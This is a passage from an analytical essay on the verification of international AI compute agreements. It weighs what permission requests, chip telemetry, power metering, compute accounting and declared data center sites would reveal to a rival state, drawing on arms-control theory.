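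Learning a run's exact compute would improve a rival's forecast of the model's ability, but the forecast could still be very poor. Suppose the rival's own estimate of the compute could be wrong by a factor of 10 either way, and its uncertainty about the developer's efficiency matches the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found. If these errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the rival's estimate of effective compute (compute adjusted for efficiency) could be wrong by a factor of about 28. Learning the exact compute would reduce this to about 11.

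But if the rival already knows the developer's efficiency to within a factor of 3, learning the exact compute reduces the possible error from a factor of about 13 to 3. So the compute figure is most useful to a rival that understands the developer's methods, perhaps through espionage, former employees or published research.

A rival could also use the requests to learn how efficiently each developer trains its models. Once a model is public, the rival can test it and compare its ability with the compute listed on the request, which means solving for b in the equation of Ho and colleagues. After several releases, the rival would know which of the host state's developers had the best methods and were therefore most worth copying or spying on. It could also estimate the abilities of a developer's next model from the request with much more confidence.

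Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have published the weights of many models, so anyone can count the parameters and, where the developers also report the number of tokens, calculate the compute with the formula. An American authorizer would therefore learn less from requests for such models than a Chinese authorizer would learn from requests for Claude or GPT. Requests for models that a Chinese developer or the Chinese military kept secret would reveal as much as those for Claude or GPT.

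Kaplan expects the size of a single run to become an even worse guide to a model's abilities. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on one run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. His view weakens the argument of *Superintelligence Strategy* less than it might seem to, because a country's total stock of chips can be a good indicator of how fast its AI will advance even when the size of one run reveals little about what one model can do. A rival could therefore learn more about the host state's prospects from a declaration of all its AI chips than from many requests for permission.

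The disclosure affects where states might set the threshold for permission. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, both use 10^26 operations. At that threshold, a rival would have received no permission requests for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. McCandlish says Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. To cover the most capable models, an authorizer would have to set the threshold at least that low, and the host state would have to describe many more runs.

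McCandlish accepts that Anthropic will lose some competitive advantage by publishing such figures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the OpenAI loss figures it contains give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki and Kaplan each decided that the benefit to safety outweighed this disadvantage. But they could choose what to publish and when, and they disclosed results for models they had already trained, whereas a host state asking for permission would have to disclose its plans.

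### What the dates add

A rival that knows when a run will end knows roughly the earliest date the model could be ready. It would still have to guess whether and when the model will be released, because developers keep training and testing models after pretraining, sometimes for months, and never release some of them. OpenAI says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the company released it in March 2023.

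A training run's end date reveals the most when the developer keeps the model to itself. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an internal model in September 2026 that scored 181.8 on its index. Fable 5.2, which was still the strongest public Claude model in early December, scored 179.4. In November, another internal model reached 186.3, which is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 and more than twice Fable 5.2's 3-point lead over OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The lead over GPT-6.2 Astra may be smaller than that, because Anthropic tested its own models under more favorable conditions than OpenAI's. A rival that judged American AI by its public models would have been months behind. If it had known when the training runs ended, it would at least have known that newer models existed.

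Two states that authorize each other's runs can compare the sizes and dates of those runs. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units of ability a year from all causes, including growth in compute. If two runs end on the same day and use equally good methods, the one with twice the compute produces a model about two and a half months ahead at that rate. But the lead disappears if the larger run's methods are five months older. A rival can therefore make a reasonable first guess about who is ahead from sizes and dates, but the guess can easily be wrong when the two sides are close.

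If the host state declares only a start date, the rival can still estimate when the run will end. A developer that fixes its methods at the start misses the improvements that appear during the run. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a developer with a target finishing date should start no more than about 1 / ln 6 = 0.56 years before it, or just under seven months. Starting earlier would lose more through outdated methods than it would gain in computing time. Epoch AI estimates the longest sensible training run in a similar way, but also accounts for improving hardware and growing budgets, which favor starting even later.

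This estimate works less well if developers keep training the same model. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining existing models and release versions along the way. One long project might then lead to several products, none of them released when a licensed run ends. But a compute cap would require developers to declare that a run continues an earlier model anyway, and this would help a rival work out which runs trained the same model.

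Dates can also be reassuring. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Outsiders can do little to check such a promise. An authorizer could check it, because the chips would not start without a request and the authorizer would see whether one arrived before the promised date. A competitor could also use the schedule to work out how long it had to catch up.

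## What would running usage records add?

A metering record would show what a developer's chips actually did, including anything that went wrong, and not just the plans described in its request for permission. Digital licenses work without such a record, but the authorizer would probably still want one to check that the host state kept to the run it declared. How much the authorizer would learn depends on which quantities the chips measure and how often they report them.

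### What chips and data centers can record

AI chips already track many of the quantities a meter would use. O'Gara and colleagues list seven and the kind of work each one indicates. The right-hand column of the table adds what a rival might infer from many readings.

| What the meter counts | Work it indicates | What a rival might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of floating-point arithmetic units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication | Number of operations |
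| Uses of integer arithmetic units | High-speed matrix multiplication | Whether the developer has moved to faster, less precise arithmetic |
| Traffic to and from memory | Moving weights, intermediate results and batches of data | Whether chips spend their time calculating or waiting for data |
| Traffic between chips | Training or inference spread over many chips | How many chips work together, and how they share the work |
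| Traffic between a chip and the rest of its computer | Saving checkpoints, distributed training, loading data | How often the developer saves the model, and how large it is |
| Energy | Utilization | When work speeds up, slows down or stops |
| Clock cycles | Utilization | Chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) |

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network, so the first two rows come closest to a direct count of training compute. Checkpoints are saved copies of a partly trained model, which let the developer resume after a failure. A checkpoint often takes 12 to 14 bytes per weight, because it also contains running averages that guide the next adjustments. If 24 terabytes left the cluster at regular intervals, a rival could estimate that the model had 1.7 to 2 trillion weights. For a mixture-of-experts model, the compute formula gives only the number of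 active weights, so the rival could divide that by the total to estimate the active share.

If each of 30,000 chips reports its totals once a week, a 96-day run produces 420,000 short reports, from which the authorizer can calculate chip-hours, operations and average utilization. If the chips instead report nine quantities every second, the same run produces about 2.2 trillion numbers. Most of the finer inferences about methods and model design need readings at least once a second.

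### What a rival could learn from a series of records

Utilization partly reflects engineering skill. The 96-day run would take 77 days if its utilization rose from 40 to 50 percent. A rival that received records from several runs could see which developers waste the least computing and how quickly each one improves. Baker and colleagues also distinguish the operations a model requires from those the hardware performs. The hardware often performs more than the model requires in training, because chips may repeat a calculation instead of fetching a stored result from slow memory. If the host state declares the required operations and the meter counts those performed, the authorizer can tell how much recalculation the developer's software relies on.

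Counters on ordinary supercomputers already provide this kind of information. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur and Kulkarni, 2025) analyzed counters from Perlmutter, an American research supercomputer, and found that memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, limited 81 percent of jobs. Of the jobs that requested chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, 55 percent never used more than half of it. A rival with similar data on an AI developer would know where the developer's engineers were struggling and which chips would help the developer most.

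The authorizer would also learn about failures that developers rarely publicize. In a large training run, every chip waits for the slowest one at each step, so one fault can stall thousands of chips. The usage record would show activity dropping across the whole cluster, then resuming after the chips loaded a checkpoint. If the developer abandoned the run and started over, the record would show the chips resuming work without loading a checkpoint.

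Usage records would seldom explain why a training run failed. *GPUAlert* (2026) describes a program that diagnoses failed training jobs from the text of their logs. On 24 logs held back for testing, it identified the type of failure 23 times. Using only the code that a program returns when it stops was barely better than guessing, because most types of failure produce the same kind of code. So a rival with only meter readings would know that a run had failed and how much computing the failure wasted, but could often only guess at the cause.

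Training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, and each run has its own typical rhythm. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the rhythm depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each step, the hardware, and how the developer divides the work among chips. If a run restarts on the same chips with a different rhythm, the rival may therefore infer that the developer has probably changed something about its method.

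Network traffic records would help a rival narrow down what changed. Developers can give each group of chips a full copy of the model and different data (data parallelism), or give each group different layers of the same model (pipeline parallelism), and they often combine the two. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) shows that this arrangement determines which chips exchange data, while the model's architecture determines how much they exchange. Engineers can calculate both without running the model. A rival could therefore try different arrangements and architectures until the calculated traffic matched the records.

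Part of this already works on real clusters. *LLMPrism* (2025) reports a test on five training jobs, each using 1,024 chips. From one minute of network flow data, the software correctly identified whether each pair of communicating chips used data or pipeline parallelism, without reading what the chips sent each other.

Over months, records would also reveal how the host state divides its computing between large training runs, experiments and serving users. A rival could tell these uses apart because a large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, most experiments use fewer chips for less time, and demand from users tends to rise and fall with their waking hours. Knowing this division may be more useful to a rival than knowing about any single run, since Kaplan considers experiments one of the main reasons compute matters for AI research. If a developer doubled the chips it used for experiments,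 a rival could expect better methods long before the developer requested permission for a run that used those methods.

### Can outsiders tell training from other work?

Researchers have recently tested how well physical measurements distinguish training from other uses of the same chips. They want to catch forbidden training, but their results also indicate how much a rival could learn from the records.

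Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200, a data-center chip. The runs included training, inference, scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their software distinguished training from the other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and was almost as accurate with only five seconds of data. It did worse on some training that the researchers had deliberately disguised. The largest tests used eight chips, far fewer than a frontier run uses.

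These counters are useful only if the authorizer trusts the chip that reports them. A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Software used these recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to it. Training is most recognizable when the chip updates the weights, because it then spends most of its time moving data rather than calculating and so draws less power.

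Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, training software to recognize only permitted work (here, inference and idling) and flag anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

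This method requires the host state to disclose more in advance, because the authorizer needs temporary access to the host state's chips to record every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. If a host state withheld recordings of a military program, the alarm would probably go off whenever the program ran. The experiment treated all training as forbidden, but an authorizer that had approved some training would have to tell one training run from another, which is harder.

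A building-wide power meter would reveal less about individual chips and be easier to install. Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea on simulated data. Their method looked for the regular rhythm of training in five-minute stretches of power readings, taken at least twice a second. It detected at least 96 percent of large runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also trigger it, and the researchers have not yet tried it on measurements from a real data center.

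*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as methods change. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model generates many answers and then learns from the results. If physical readings became ambiguous, the authorizer would have a reason to ask what the chips were computing.

### What the same signals reveal about a model

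Rahman and Tajdari call the nine counters privacy-preserving because reading them gives no direct access to weights, training data or the settings of a run, though someone may be able to infer the settings. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used a chip's power and temperature to work out the design of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The details they recovered included the layers and the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate words to one another. Their software needed only an ordinary user's access to the machine.

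*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Nvidia responded by recommending that operators turn these readings off when several customers share a chip or when the work is confidential. It also describes an earlier attack that used the amount of traffic between a chip and its computer to identify which language model the chip was running. Two of the nine counters measure that traffic. A host state that handed over second-by-second readings would give its rival the data that Nvidia advises customers to protect.

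Sensors placed near the chips could pick up more. All electronics emit faint electromagnetic waves that vary with the calculation, which makes them a side channel (an unintended source of information). In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted a neural network's weights from these waves, measured close to the part of the chip that performs most AI arithmetic. They also found early signs that language models' weights and settings leak at a greater distance, and they detected a chip's emissions from a meter away through glass. The host state would therefore have to make sure that a device installed to measure power could not measure anything else.

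A rival would be more likely to use metering records to choose between a few plausible designs than to reconstruct a secret frontier model. These experiments don't show that such a reconstruction is possible. *Energon* used publicly available models, so its results could be checked against known designs, and a frontier model runs on many chips at once. Choosing between designs could still save the rival months of experiments if, for example, the records showed that a leading developer had abandoned a design the rival was about to try.

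### Why a host state would have to account for all its computing

Records of an approved run can't show whether the host state is running a forbidden one elsewhere. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the host state prove that no forbidden run took place partly by proving which runs did. In this scheme, each chip saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory at random times, and the developer keeps a transcript of every run, with its training data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors pick chips at random and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a transcript that would have produced it. A snapshot without a convincing match is evidence of hidden training.

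Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would need to examine in a state that has 100,000. A forbidden run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, spread over a year, would occupy about 4 percent of the chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 percent of the chips used in the run will have saved one within a month. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.8 percent chance of holding evidence, and 60 inspections a year give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one such chip. For a run of 10^25 operations, the same chance requires 771 inspections a year.

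A permission threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic recommends, would require about 13 times as many inspections as one near 10^26. At each inspection, the developer might have to explain another piece of its work. Even if inspectors never saw the contents of a transcript, they could count the runs and learn which chips each one used.

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which produce no weights to save. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to identify such work, so he would exempt some chips from monitoring and press states to reduce the exempt share over time. But even a small exemption can allow a large unmonitored training run. If a state with a million chips exempted 5 percent of them, those 50,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days at 40 percent utilization.

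Baker and colleagues developed this logic into compute accounting, which means checking that declared uses explain nearly all the capacity of known AI chips. In one version, electricity meters on the servers measure how many chip-hours the host state used. The authorizer then calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

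The authorizer has to assume high utilization, because otherwise an efficient developer could finish its declared work early and use the remaining time in secret. But an honest, less efficient developer will then seem to have used more chip time than its declared work required. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second. If the authorizer assumes 50 percent, it will expect the run to take only 56 million. The difference of about 14 million would be enough for a hidden run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the host state would have to prove that its engineers had done worse than expected.

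Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifying side could help such developers reach the assumed utilization. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology, though they expect the gains to be limited. Neither Washington nor Beijing would be keen to make the other's AI clusters more efficient. The host state could instead explain the gap, but that could require much more disclosure than the original record. When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues would have the verifier first ask for clarification, then conduct focused investigations. In extreme cases, inspectors might read the developer's code or demand that clusters shut down while they investigate.

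Other versions compare the chips' power draw with what the declared work should need, or check whether the pattern of power use over time fits that work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone only weakly limit how much hidden computing is possible, and that tighter limits require the host state to declare more about its work and let the verifier rerun parts of it.

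Even a company that only serves a chatbot to millions of people would have to explain its chip-hours, and a rival could use the total to estimate how popular the service was and what it cost to run. O'Gara and colleagues expect that monitoring would also have to cover government and military chips, although information about them is especially sensitive. If the host state left a large military cluster out of the records, the rival couldn't rule out a forbidden run there, but including it would reveal how much AI computing the military uses and how quickly that amount is growing.

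The host state could legitimately keep some of this work out of the accounts. Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work, which could include weapons simulations, to processors not specialized for AI. They also suggest monitoring only uses on the scale of thousands of chips running for several months, which would spare most universities and small companies.

An agreement that restricts only training would reduce the disclosure further. The host state would have to show how much of its computing capacity went to training and how much to everything else, but would account in detail only for the training. The authorizer would still learn that split, but not which customers, agencies or military units used the rest.

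## What would sites and timing reveal that satellites and spies do not?

Large AI data centers are hard to hide, so a rival already knows roughly where many of the host state's chips are and how much electricity they can draw. It usually doesn't know who is using them, for what, or on which days. Requests for permission would mainly reveal those details, along with the addresses of any sites the rival had missed.

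### What a rival can already see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five ways a state can look for forbidden data centers and training runs in another country without that country's consent. A rival can use the same methods to study permitted ones.

| Method | What a rival looks for | How the other state can evade it |
|---|---|---|
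| Satellite and aerial images | Cooling units, heat, deliveries of equipment | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Insiders | Reports from employees, contractors or local residents | Keep the staff small and the work secret |
| Energy monitoring | Power use typical of a large cluster | Disguise the power use, or build inside a power plant |
| Customs data | A sudden rise in imports of AI chips | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
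| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |

Intelligence agencies can also recruit spies, break into networks and intercept communications. Baker and colleagues list these methods among the ways to verify an agreement, but consider their effectiveness unclear.

The results of satellite imaging are the easiest to judge, because Epoch AI publishes a database of AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts estimate a site's size. They recognize an AI data center by its external cooling equipment, its rows of backup generators and its electrical substation. From the number and size of the cooling fans, they work out how much heat the site can remove and therefore how much power its computers can draw. If they don't know how many chips the site has, they estimate the number:

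chips = power of the computing equipment ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's power draw by an overhead of 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the network between servers. If each chip draws 1,000 watts, a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment holds about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time, so the real number could easily be as low as 41,000 or as high as 80,000.

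A rival also has to guess which chips a data center uses. Two Chinese data centers have about 170 megawatts of power each, but their estimated computing capacities differ by a factor of 2.5. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that Alibaba's site in Hebei is equivalent to only 32,000, because the site probably uses the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

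More is published about American sites. Developers need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often give the number and capacity of the generators, sometimes with blueprints of the site. Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, published the site's power capacity and number of chips. Epoch AI has six sources for that site, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. With less evidence, analysts can make large errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

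Company announcements are less reliable than permits or pictures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with images of the same sites. The developer of a data center in the United Arab Emirates said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from early that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024, but aerial photographs showed 35 by the following April.

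Public mapping has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the database in November 2025 with 13 American sites. A year later Epoch AI covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. It estimates that these hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent.

Most of the mapped sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas. China had only three of the 86 sites in the September version, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of the data that attributes the low number to the difficulty of verifying Chinese sites from open sources. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025. Some of these may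 be small or never open, but the public map clearly misses a great deal.

Intelligence services have better satellites and sources of their own, so they presumably know more than Epoch AI, but outsiders cannot say how much more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like identity checks on customers who rent it, and expresses only the hope that officials secretly keep a credible estimate.

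### What a request adds to the map

Even a perfect image of a data center doesn't show who is using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI often can't tell how much of a site each customer uses. It has the same problem in China, where its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221-megawatt data center building by building but identifies ByteDance as the user only speculatively. A request that named the developer and the site would identify the user. After several requests, the rival would know which developers depended on which providers, and which developers had no alternative.

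Exact dates would probably add the most to what a rival already knows. The Federation of American Scientists finds that satellite images show construction well but reveal little about ongoing activity, since a finished building looks much the same every day. Epoch AI concluded that one building at Huawei's site was operating based on the cars parked outside and a colored blur over its spinning fans. It judged the building not fully operational on March 5 and operational on May 12, so its estimate of the starting date could be off by two months.

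Many training runs can now start and finish between two such images. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. If a developer could use all of it for one run, with 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, the run would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a day. The same run would take 18 days at Huawei's site. An electricity meter might show that the chips were busy, but they would probably be busy without that run too. A rival would learn of that particular run only from a well-placed spy or from the request.

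A request that listed several sites for one run would also reveal how well the developer can train over long distances, which satellites can't show. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center whether or not a network connects them. A rival that learned a developer could combine sites hundreds of kilometers apart would have to revise its estimate of the largest run the host state could attempt. The rival would also know which sites the run depended on.

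The host state would care most about sites the rival has not found. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many data centers below 100 megawatts. The 57,000 chips in the example above, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent utilization, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 50 days. So a military program could train a large model at a site unnoticed outside the host state, and a full declaration would reveal its location.

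The host state can't be sure which of its sites the rival has found when the form is due. If it leaves out a site the rival knows about, the rival can accuse it of cheating, but if it declares one the rival had missed, it discloses a secret unnecessarily. Careful officials would probably declare the commercial sites and argue about the rest, which is one reason to expect long negotiations over what counts as an AI data center.

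A declaration also helps the rival study undeclared sites. Epoch AI can check its estimates against exact cooling figures for only two data centers. A rival that received the true power and number of chips for several dozen could adjust its methods until its estimates matched those figures, then apply the methods to buildings the host state had not declared.

### Reading strategy from requests

Satellites show that a state is expanding its AI program before its requests to authorize training runs do. At Huawei's site, a building takes about two years from the start of its outer shell to operation, so a rival can see new capacity coming long before anyone asks to use it. Requests would show how the state chooses to use that capacity over the next few weeks. An analyst would look for changes in the pattern of requests, though most such changes have more than one explanation.

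| Pattern in the requests | What a rival might conclude | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many more runs during a diplomatic crisis | The host state is preparing for a conflict | New chips have arrived, or developers fear that the authorizer will soon stop approving runs |
| Training at a site that used to serve customers | The government is putting AI development ahead of business | The developer has moved its customers to newer chips elsewhere |
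| A large run by an unknown organization at a remote site | A secret state program has begun | A new company has found cheap electricity |
| A run that ends early, or weeks without requests | The research has failed, or training has moved to hidden sites | Chips are faulty, power is short, or the developer has paused for safety work |

Ordinary growth in a state's computing capacity could look like a surge in training. The record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If a state's total capacity grew at that rate and it kept using the same share for training, it would request about 35 percent more compute every quarter without any change in strategy. A rival looking for a change in strategy would have to subtract this growth, which is uneven because capacity jumps as each building opens.

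Even a real surge would usually be a false alarm if crises are rare. Suppose the host state prepares for a conflict in 2 percent of quarters. Requests surge in 60 percent of those quarters and, for ordinary reasons, in 10 percent of the others. When the rival sees a surge, the probability that the host state is preparing for a conflict is:

0.02 × 0.60 ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.11

The numbers are invented, but they show why a suspicious pattern is weak evidence by itself. If the rival had already put the chance of a conflict at 30 percent because of troop movements, the same surge would raise it to 72 percent. Requests would therefore be most useful to a rival with other good intelligence, and an anxious government with poor intelligence could easily read too much into them.

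Remote locations are also a poor sign of secrecy, at least in China. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is a long way from the country's largest cities, but companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Apple have built data centers there, and an Alibaba Cloud employee told Caixin Global that cheap renewable power was a major attraction. DeepSeek's job advertisements revealed its plan for a data center in the city, as CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reported in April. A rival that saw only a request from a new site in Inner Mongolia might suspect a military project, even if the developer had openly advertised jobs there.

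Pauses are the hardest pattern to interpret. Anthropic's recent delay of its next pretraining run, for example, would look the same in a list of requests as several weeks of hardware failures. Each side would also know that the other was watching, so a host state that wanted to seem strong could request runs it never intended to start, and one that wanted to seem harmless could postpone runs until after a summit. If the rival had usage records, it could check the requests against them, but the records would show only whether a run took place, not why.

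The rival could draw some fairly safe inferences from the form. If a government agency requested its first large run, the rival would know that the agency had a training program. If a developer that had never exceeded 10^25 FLOP asked for 10^27, the rival could infer that it had obtained far more computing power or was using much more of what it had. Inferences about the host state's intentions would be less safe, because they depend on assumptions that the rival usually can't test.

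### Would a list of sites help an attacker?

In 2025, Baker and colleagues ranked lists of sites as less sensitive than declarations of use, and compared the risk of attack to the risk that nuclear powers accepted for their bases. They wrote this before several armed forces attacked data centers in 2026.

Iranian drones struck Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The sites were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that by then, six months after the strikes, Amazon was telling customers to leave and could give no date for reopening. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed a cruise missile attack on Amazon's main hub in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub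 in Bahrain* (2026).

Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's data centers since the autumn. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) cites the drones' manufacturer as saying that Ukrainian drones hit the largest data center of Yandex, a Russian technology company, in October and disabled several of its modules. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) counted three Russian data centers hit by October 22. On October 19, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a Ukrainian telecom company's data center beyond repair, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) describes Ukraine's October strikes as a further setback for Russia's AI industry,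 which was already short of chips and electricity.

None of these attackers needed the other side to declare its sites, which supports Baker and colleagues on the main point. Declaring an address reveals little when the building is already on a public map, as all the largest American data centers are. The host state loses something only when it declares a site that the rival hadn't found.

The attacks give less reason for confidence in deterrence, which Baker and colleagues suggest could reduce the risk. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, yet it struck data centers in a country that has thousands. But Russia and Ukraine had been at war for years, and Iran hit American companies' buildings in the Gulf, not in the United States. Fear of retaliation may well protect data centers in America and China during peacetime. It would protect them much less once a war had begun, or against sabotage and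 cyberattacks that the attacker could deny.

The comparison with nuclear bases is weak in other ways. An attack on a nuclear base threatens a country's ability to retaliate and could start a nuclear war, so everyone has an overwhelming reason to avoid it. An attack on a privately owned data center is far less likely to start one. The nuclear powers spread their weapons among many silos, aircraft and submarines so that enough would survive a first strike, whereas AI developers have concentrated their chips to make training efficient. The five largest data centers in Epoch AI's database are all American and have 28 percent of the power capacity of the 99 listed. All five depend on cooling equipment in the open or on the roof.

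Baker and colleagues also mention shielding. Tom's Hardware reports that the United Arab Emirates is considering underground data centers. An attacker could still target the cooling system, since heat has to leave the building, or the substation instead of the chips. An underground site is also harder to see from above, so a state with well-protected sites would give away more by declaring their locations.

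An authorizer would have both the list of sites and the training requests. Baker and colleagues rank the two kinds of declaration separately, but an attacker could combine them to work out which building was training the most advanced model that month. The attacker might still gain less than it hoped, because developers save checkpoints. If they keep a recent copy somewhere else, an attack in the middle of a run would destroy chips and cause delay, but the model would survive. Months of delay could be enough for a government that only wanted to slow its rival down.

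### The same form in an open and a secretive country

China would reveal more than the United States by filling in the same form. American developers would give away little by declaring the location and power of their large commercial sites, because local permits, company reports and public images already show most of it. Less is public about Chinese sites. Epoch AI has mapped few Chinese data centers and sometimes can't name their users, and its earlier dataset of AI supercomputers anonymizes the Chinese systems and rounds their specifications.

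Chinese local governments do advertise the projects they attract, though, and one announced in September that a new building at Huawei's site had passed an important step toward opening. Official approvals can be revealing too. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes a Bloomberg investigation of planned data centers, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, where local authorities had authorized construction.

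According to the same investigation, the planned data centers were to use Nvidia chips that American export rules restrict. If Chinese developers had to list the type and serial number of every chip, they would reveal to the United States which restricted chips they owned, and American officials could use the serial numbers to trace the suppliers. American developers have no comparable problem with Chinese law. China might therefore refuse to declare chip types even if it were willing to declare the sites.

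The United States would lose more than China would from declaring how it uses its sites, because its leading developers publish less about their models than several Chinese developers do. If both countries filled out the same form, the United States would mainly learn where Chinese AI computing takes place, and China would mainly learn what American developers use their computing for.

Neither difference is permanent. If public mapping of Chinese sites grows as fast as it did in the United States, Beijing will protect much less by leaving those sites off the form. American developers could also become more secretive about new sites, especially after a year in which armed forces bombed data centers in four countries.

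## What happened when states had to show a rival their secrets?

Governments and companies have often had to show a rival their secrets to get something they wanted. Some arms control agreements required states to open their factories to inspectors. More recently, China has required foreign companies to describe their products and customers before buying its rare earths, and the United States has required Chinese companies to describe their data centers and customers before buying its chips.

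### Why arms control is rare

An arms race is expensive for both sides, so both should prefer a deal that preserves the balance of power and saves money. Many scholars think such deals are rare because each side expects the other to cheat. A state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that would help the other side fight or build weapons.

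In their model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. A deal saves both of them the cost of an arms race, and the monitored state loses its share of the savings if the monitor catches it cheating. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, the monitored state complies only if:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the amount the deal saves the two states, which is also the largest reward the monitor could offer for compliance. G is how much better off the state would be if it got the weapon than if the monitor caught and punished it, and k is the cost of the effort.

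Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The monitored state will then comply if the monitor has at least a 33 percent chance of detecting cheating. If the weapon is more decisive, so that G rises to 100, that chance must be at least 89 percent.

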